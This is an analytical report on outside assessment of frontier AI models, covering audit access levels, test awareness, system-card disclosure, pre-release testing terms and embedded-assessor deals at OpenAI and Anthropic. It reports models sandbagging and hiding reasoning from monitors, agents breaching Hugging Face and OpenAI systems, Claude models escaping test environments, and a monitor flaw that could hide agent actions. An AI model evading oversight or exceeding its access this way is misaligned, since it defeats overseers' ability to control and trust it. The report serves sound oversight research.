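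Public access is still not enough for some black-box methods. Ordinary chat products do not offer prefilling, raw text continuation or control over the user's messages, so an assessor usually needs the developer to allow them. These methods reveal much less about how the model works than its weights or activations would, so a developer gives up less by agreeing.

One experiment, by contrast, found that deeper access helped a great deal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models before and after fine-tuning. An AI investigator that could see the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details. But the traces of fine-tuning seem to be a side effect of training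 on a narrow set of examples. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, most of the traces disappeared. Cywiński and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier draft of their own work, where white-box tools did unrealistically well on one model. The advantage shrank once they added unrelated conversations to that model's training.

Tools for reading activations have not yet proved useful outside such specially trained models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary use, such as a model making a strange coding mistake, and asked an AI agent whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three activation-reading tools than by reading the transcript. The researchers had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

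Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards, for example to support a claim that a model considered its way around a permission legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, say that both outsiders and insiders should treat such causal claims as only suggestive, and that most of these case studies don't show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. They tested simpler behaviours than those in system cards, so the tools may do better there. But an assessor who receives a tool's results from a developer should ask for the transcripts too.

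### Models that recognise tests

Any conclusion drawn from a model's outputs depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is getting weaker. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

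The measurement has limitations. Every model that judged the records found those written by Anthropic's Claude models more like real use, and the researchers had to correct for this. They also measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted. There is evidence that models do this too. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

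Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. Recognising a test may also lead a model to behave badly in a simulation, because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake, or to hold back on a test of dangerous abilities.

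More queries cannot fix this. Sending 3,000 requests for malicious software, instead of the 300 in the previous section's example, would tighten the limit on the model's failure rate only in conditions that look like the test, and the model may behave differently elsewhere.

Deeper access offers some ways around the problem. An assessor with a sample of real conversations can write more realistic tests. One who can read the chain of thought can look for remarks about being tested, although their absence proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. One with white-box access can weaken the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which doing so altered safety-relevant behaviour.

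### Which questions need depth, and which need volume

Seeing inside a model adds little when an assessor wants to measure how often something happens across a known set of cases, such as how often the model refuses ordinary requests or how much its results differ between groups. The assessor mainly needs to run many tests, and may still depend on the developer or deployer for realistic cases. This assumes the model does not answer differently when it recognises a test.

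For finding the most that a model can do, however, the sandbagging game suggests that permission to fine-tune helps more than permission to look at activations. Checking whether a developer's reported answers are genuine requires internal signals or, better, control over the machine that runs the model.

The evidence on finding hidden aims is mixed, and it favours combining several methods. White-box tools can suggest where to look, and behavioural experiments can then test those leads. Assessors with more time and skill also learn much more from the same level of access. Raw access to activations helped little until researchers had put much effort into building usable tools from it.

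None of these experiments measured how much governance records, incident logs or staff interviews add to an audit. Yet much of the access auditors ask for is of this kind, and there may be no other way to check a claim about how a company trained or released its model. The case for granting it rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

The planted flaws are also a poor guide to how hard a real audit would be. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of training at the end, whereas a real flaw may develop over months and spread more widely through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make their models easier to audit than real ones. Most of the investigators also knew there was a flaw to find, while real assessors have to decide whether one exists. In the sandbagging game, the one that included innocent models, the investigators at first accused every one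 of them.

The size of the models tested also matters. The classifiers in the bias experiment took five numbers as input, and the largest language model in the lie-detection experiment had 72 billion parameters and was openly available. Frontier models are more capable, and the trend that Li and colleagues found suggests that they are also better at recognising tests, which would make evidence from outputs less reliable than it was in these experiments. It is unknown how much more an audit would then find with deeper access. Only a frontier model's developer, or an outsider with the developer's permission, could find out by comparing every level of access on that model.

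## What can outsiders learn about a new model by the time it is released?

Most people learn about a new frontier model from its system card, the document in which the developer describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The card usually comes out on the day of release. A few organisations know more by then because the developer invited them to test the model beforehand under contract and for a limited time.

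### What developers publish

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses some of the model's weaknesses. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it.

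The card's section on data and training, however, describes the training data in one sentence. OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It had written slightly more about o3, its flagship model of early 2025. The o3 card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, named three sources: the public internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. The report gave OpenAI no credit for this description because it left unclear how the company had obtained the data. An assessor could not learn from either description whether a model had been trained on material about dangerous biology or on the questions in a public test.

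OpenAI also changed the Astra card after release. By the end of September it had corrected scores on a set of health questions that had come from a misconfigured test, and removed a chart from the section on how the model reasons about being graded. It had also expanded its description of the limits of the alignment tests, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Anyone who decided to use Astra in its first week had only the earlier version of the card.

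The report on o3 belongs to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic study of what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company adequately discloses one piece of information. The average score was about 41, compared with 37 in the first edition, in 2023, and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the study's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

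The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much less developers now disclose. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, without which the average would have been about 49. Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

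Developers disclose least about how they make their models. Companies averaged 9.2 of the 34 points available for data, computing power and other inputs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Companies did better on the model and its release (13.8 of 30) and on how people use it and under what rules (17.8 of 36). But six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned nothing in the category covering basic facts such as a model's size and architecture.

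Most developers publish test results, but outsiders can rarely check them because the developers give too little detail about their methods for others to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had memorized the answers.

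Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit a report, the researchers searched websites, code repositories and papers, and had an AI agent do the same search separately. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. An assurance firm preparing a single audit is unlikely to search as thoroughly as either.

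### Who tests a model early, and which version

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company involves outsiders before a release. Some organisations run their own tests on an early version and draw their own conclusions. Others review OpenAI's methods, as METR did for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI says that few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat experiments of that size, and that it changed its final procedure after the reviewers commented. Specialists in fields such as biology also try the model on tasks from their own work and fill in surveys about how much it would help a novice.

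The organisations that OpenAI names as running their own tests specialise in the risks of frontier models. They include METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, puts the whole field at only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the 524 suppliers that DSIT counted in the UK do other kinds of work, and a firm that audits hiring software would have little reason to expect an invitation to test a new model.

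By default, OpenAI gives testers a model it intends to release, and it provides deeper access when it thinks a test requires it. For GPT-5, organisations that tested hacking and biology received versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also showed testers selected internal results. Its account does not mention letting testers fine-tune closed models or inspect their internals, although fine-tuning best revealed a model's full ability in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

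Developers sometimes offer a statement about their evidence instead of the evidence itself. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Such a statement has some value because a false one would embarrass the company if exposed. But METR could not learn from it how OpenAI's internal tests worked or whether they were good.

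SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that what outside testers can learn depends on which version of a model they get. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions and gave SecureBio several checkpoints, including a helpful-only one. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version with its safeguards refused. The helpful-only version found a way past a commercial screening tool in most attempts, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. SecureBio could not have reported this ability if it had tested only the safeguarded version.

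SecureBio's published results come from a checkpoint it was told was representative of the version OpenAI would launch. A tester in this position has no obvious way to confirm that the public receives the same model unless the developer lets someone compare digital fingerprints of the two.

Access to the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI credits it with letting outside assessors find cases of sandbagging and scheming that they might otherwise have missed. If newer models are as good at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning as Astra appears to be, assessors will find less in it, and a clean transcript will be weaker evidence than it was for GPT-5.

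### How many days testers get

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of assessors, has drawn up a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is also appropriate for most evaluations.

Actual periods have been much shorter. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for Astra, but NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and had only four days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR received only an earlier version of GPT-4.5, a week before the model's release that year, according to a METR page that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Palisade Research, a non-profit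 that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

These few cases come from organisations that chose to disclose their terms, and some testers may get longer. Still, the cases span two developers and two years, and none comes close to 20 business days.

With so little time, testers may have to leave a doubtful result unexplained. Apollo raised such a doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception, because the model may have been honest or may have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer's full test reports and transcripts could help an assessor tell the difference, but these take time to read, so access for only a few days is of limited use.

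Outsiders learn some things about a model only after its release. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with more than 90% for the best models SecureBio has tested. The delay in learning this probably did little harm because access was so limited. If a model went straight to the public, outside testers would be looking for weaknesses at the same time as people who wanted to exploit them.

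Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that outside testing is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". No law requires them to admit outside testers, so a tester who asks for four weeks can be left with nothing. Developers also have practical reasons to keep tests short, since they need staff to support the testers and a delay loses them sales. The model may also change before release, so an assessor who starts 20 business days ahead may examine a version that differs from the final one, but waiting for the final version leaves only days for testing. A developer could solve this by giving early access and then a shorter period to repeat the main tests on the final version, but that would take more of its staff's time.

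### Release pace against assessment time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, keeps an index that combines models' results on many tests. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on that index changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. An assessment of 20 business days takes four weeks, so assessors who began on release day would typically have about three weeks to write the report, clear it for publication and publish it before another model took the lead.

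A developer can release a model quickly even when it is worried about it, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, citing tests from the previous few days. The release began 27 days later. An outside assessor given the model on the day of the announcement would have had about 19 business days, roughly the minimum in AEF-1, and SecureBio had four. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the release began, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to Astra's system card.

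The seven-week figure, however, counts changes of lead among all developers, so no single company replaces its best model that often. Models also stay in use after they lose the lead. A bank that builds a customer service tool on a model may keep using that model for a year or more, so an assessment published two months after release would still be useful to the bank. The pace matters most for assessments meant to inform the decision to release a model, because they cannot do so if they arrive late.

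It also makes tools expensive. An assessor who spends three months building a test for one generation of models may find that the next generation passes it easily or recognises it as a test. Assessors who are invited in two weeks before release get almost no warning of this. They would have more if they could see what developers were working on, the kind of access the government's roadmap discusses under "innovation".

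### What testers may publish

OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they write before they publish it. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI has published excerpts from these contracts. Under one of them, unreleased models, their outputs, the work the tester produces using the models, and the terms of the agreement are all confidential. This may help explain why OpenAI's documents on o3, as Stanford CRFM noted, named the outside testers but did not disclose the terms of the tests or any payments. A tester bound by such a clause would need OpenAI's permission to disclose that information.

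Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. It exempts non-commercial research on the version of a model that the public can use, and its duty of confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field, because at the recent pace the lead on Epoch's index changes hands about 15 times in that period.

The right to reuse the work matters most to commercial firms. Under the first excerpt, testers may use what they produced for research, publication and teaching if the use is "not commercial in nature". A non-profit such as METR can work under these terms, but a company that wanted to turn its findings about an unreleased model into a testing product would need further permission. The excerpts are illustrations and individual contracts may differ, but on these terms pre-release testing would do little to help private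 suppliers develop the tools that DSIT wants them to sell.

Company approval of testers' reports has not stopped critical or detailed work from appearing. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 both came out after OpenAI had reviewed them. Outsiders can't see whether any tester withdrew, softened or never wrote up a finding. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, although it takes no payment.

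Some assessors set their own terms. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, lists which model versions it received and how long it had them, and says publicly if it considers the access insufficient. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio tells readers whether any removal affects its conclusions. But an unfavourable result can itself involve confidential information, such as a weakness in an unpublished filter. Whether readers learn of it then depends on what SecureBio and the developer decide counts as confidential.

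### Government institutes and everyone else

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. In 2025 OpenAI gave both institutes early versions of o3. CAISI tested the model's hacking and biology abilities. AISI tested these along with its chemistry abilities and its ability to act autonomously, and also received an early version of the safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI gave both institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

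Being part of the state seems to make an invitation more likely, though it doesn't guarantee more time, as the institute's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. OpenAI lists its work with the two institutes separately from its contracts with third-party assessors. An institute has no paying clients and can bring in expertise on weapons and cyberattacks from elsewhere in government. A private firm may well work for several developers, and Charnock and colleagues note the worry that such firms could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

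The AI Security Institute's access does not extend to private assurance firms. The Institute depends on developers' goodwill, which it would probably lose if it gave a model or a confidential document to a company the developer had not chosen. Assurance firms can read any findings the Institute publishes, but a firm that has to sign its own conclusion about a client's system must examine the evidence itself.

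Most such firms therefore start work once a model is on sale, with the same access as any customer. The developer's safeguards hide part of what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests can leave the assessor with too few answers for a reliable statistical result. The public version of Astra will not write working demonstrations of how to exploit a security flaw, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI plans to give users it trusts access to the fuller abilities later. An assurance firm without that access can test whether Astra refuses to attack a client's network, but has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

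## What do embedded assessors get to see?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arranging for outside assessors to work temporarily inside their companies, with access to internal models and records that pre-release testers seldom get. The companies call these outsiders embedded assessors or embedded evaluators. How much an embedded assessor can see depends on an agreement with the company, and these agreements vary widely.

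### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three researchers to its premises to study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, under a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, sets out their findings and the terms of their access.

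The investigation covered seven agreed questions, such as how the agents had worked together and how they had justified taking part. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could explain what the agents had done but had no mandate to judge OpenAI's response.

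OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. In a first report to the company, the researchers raised questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clear these up and run more experiments. Their second report noted that the data was still incomplete, and on a third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If they had been given only the two days first planned, they would have had to publish with their doubts about the data unresolved.

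They also had more material than they could read. The three researchers were on site for six days, so reading every transcript would have meant more than 70 a day each, and the transcripts were extremely long. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to the American magazine Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

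METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. In a statement at the front, they say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

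Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. But an assessor who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful even if the company never asks for it, and no contract term would remove that reason.

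### A test of the monitors

METR and Redwood tried a different arrangement at OpenAI around the same time. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

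In about three weeks, the two outsiders found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system, even though the company had far more information and staff. Agents could have used one of these vulnerabilities to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. These findings are better evidence for the value of internal access than the experiments with planted flaws could provide, but they come from a single exercise and don't show which part of the access led to them.

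The public learned much less from this work than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

METR had obtained internal information from developers before its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote a public one after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. The exercise assessed the companies themselves, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically,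 whether or not anyone was releasing a model.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Altman promised "employee-like access", a term that no agreed standard defined.

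Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for this kind of access, noting that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer uses its models internally long before it releases them, and a badly behaved model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. SecureBio could not have found either kind of problem in its four days with Astra before release, or even in 20 days.

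On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles it wanted them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because a fix would not undo the breach.

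### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under a White House accord on AI safety.

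OpenAI says it may give assessors internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". These include checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice; six people, four months | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Using model internals to monitor and debug training |
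| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI has approved | None listed | Researchers who can give context | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
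| Publication | Two reports | Findings | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds |
| Redaction by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's usual policy | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |

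Apollo's assessment is the broadest of the four. In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims about "subversion" that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that the company would detect any reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) turns these claims into questions for the pilot.

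The claim about training is like the earlier example of a developer who says its training did not reward deception, and Apollo will get much of the evidence needed to check it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and data, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any reasoning the model wrote down. Apollo may also query checkpoints from the middle of training.

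But this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI may also withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. If Apollo finds no rewarded subversion in the runs it sees, it can say so about those runs. It would need all the runs, or a random sample of them, to say the same of OpenAI's training in general.

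METR's agreement gives it more freedom within a smaller area. METR will examine the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI has done, looking for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities and can sample the run's checkpoints and transcripts. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring system, but have not yet agreed on the assessment's scope.

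METR had asked for more in a proposal, published in October, for assessing how badly a developer's AI agents might plausibly behave. It called for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

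Starting with the largest run is sensible because it may well produce OpenAI's most capable model. But assessors would learn nothing from a clean result about the rest of what the company runs. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used several models, so an assessment of a single run would have covered some of them at best.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, gives the terms in more detail than the other public accounts. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, which is longer than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard calls for, even allowing for the holidays. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and can run some of their own tests on the models. OpenAI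 approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model deceives its users more often than the public one does, the committee would learn this but the public would not be told, even though Apollo's case for embedded assessment rests partly on the danger from models in internal use.

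Goodfire has a different role from the other three. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers will be the main users of the results, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This looks more like a specialist service to the developer than third-party assessment, and thezvi likens it to contract work. If Goodfire helped fix a model and then vouched for it, Goodfire would partly be checking its own work. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that recently discussed a sale to a developer is in an awkward position to judge that developer.

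### Company attestation and the right to describe limits

Assessors learn some of the most useful things from conversations with employees. But under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its researchers cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that the team switched off one of its monitors for two weeks because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it if it found one. If the records were unclear, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the account, correct it or decline. If it declined, Apollo could say so in its report and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

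Such a rule makes sense because engineers misremember things or know only part of the story, and a formal confirmation turns a casual remark into a statement the company has to answer for. But the rule also lets the company veto the evidence most likely to be missing from its records. Employees may also speak less freely if they know their employer will have to confirm what they said.

This kind of attestation differs from the one OpenAI gave METR for earlier tests, which was a substitute for results METR had not seen. Apollo will have heard the evidence first, so it can judge whether the company's statement matches it.

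Apollo also has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has a similar right to state whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

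These rights matter because readers can't otherwise tell why a report leaves something out. If a report mentions no subversion during internal use, the assessor may have searched a year of logs and found none, or may have seen only a week of logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors hold an unjustified refusal of access against the company, but readers can do the same only if the assessor may tell them about it. The November terms are clearly better on this point than those of the summer's monitoring exercise, though they still don't give readers the missing evidence. If OpenAI removes the transcripts behind a finding, the public has to trust Apollo's judgement instead of OpenAI's, which is an improvement only to the extent that Apollo is independent and competent.

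### Anthropic, Accenture and Faculty

Tom's Guide reported in early October that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator would be the consultancy Accenture, working mainly through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. Anthropic intends to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, which is more than any of the four organisations at OpenAI has, but it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled. Without settled reporting rules, evaluators could have wide access and still publish little.

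Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, as is usual for an audit. But the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. A finding that damaged confidence in Anthropic's models could hurt that business.

In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. For much the same reason, rules for financial auditors restrict the other services they may sell to audit clients. Accenture's size may make it easier to supply staff and run long engagements than it would be for a small non-profit, but a large firm without a joint venture could do the same, so this doesn't address the evaluators' objection.

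In early October, Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. METR already works with the company in other ways. It was investigating incidents in which Claude models had escaped from test environments, and it had assessed, without pay, whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, but METR approved the final text. According to the summary, it does not assess the model's alignment.

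Transluce and METR take no payment from OpenAI and have no comparable joint business with it, but their access is narrow. Accenture has been promised broad access but has much closer commercial ties to OpenAI. An assessor with both independence and broad access would be more convincing than any of the three.

### Is this employee-level access?

Several critics say that OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She added that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team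 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed made similar criticisms. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three have reason to resent the company, but they also saw its dealings with assessors from the inside.

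Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The newsletter thezvi says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest to doing so. It would last about eight weeks in early 2027 and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

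OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says OpenAI is giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

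The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. An employee who notices something odd can usually search the code, read old discussions and ask whoever wrote the program. An embedded assessor has to request each step outside the agreed scope, and each request shows the company what the assessor suspects.

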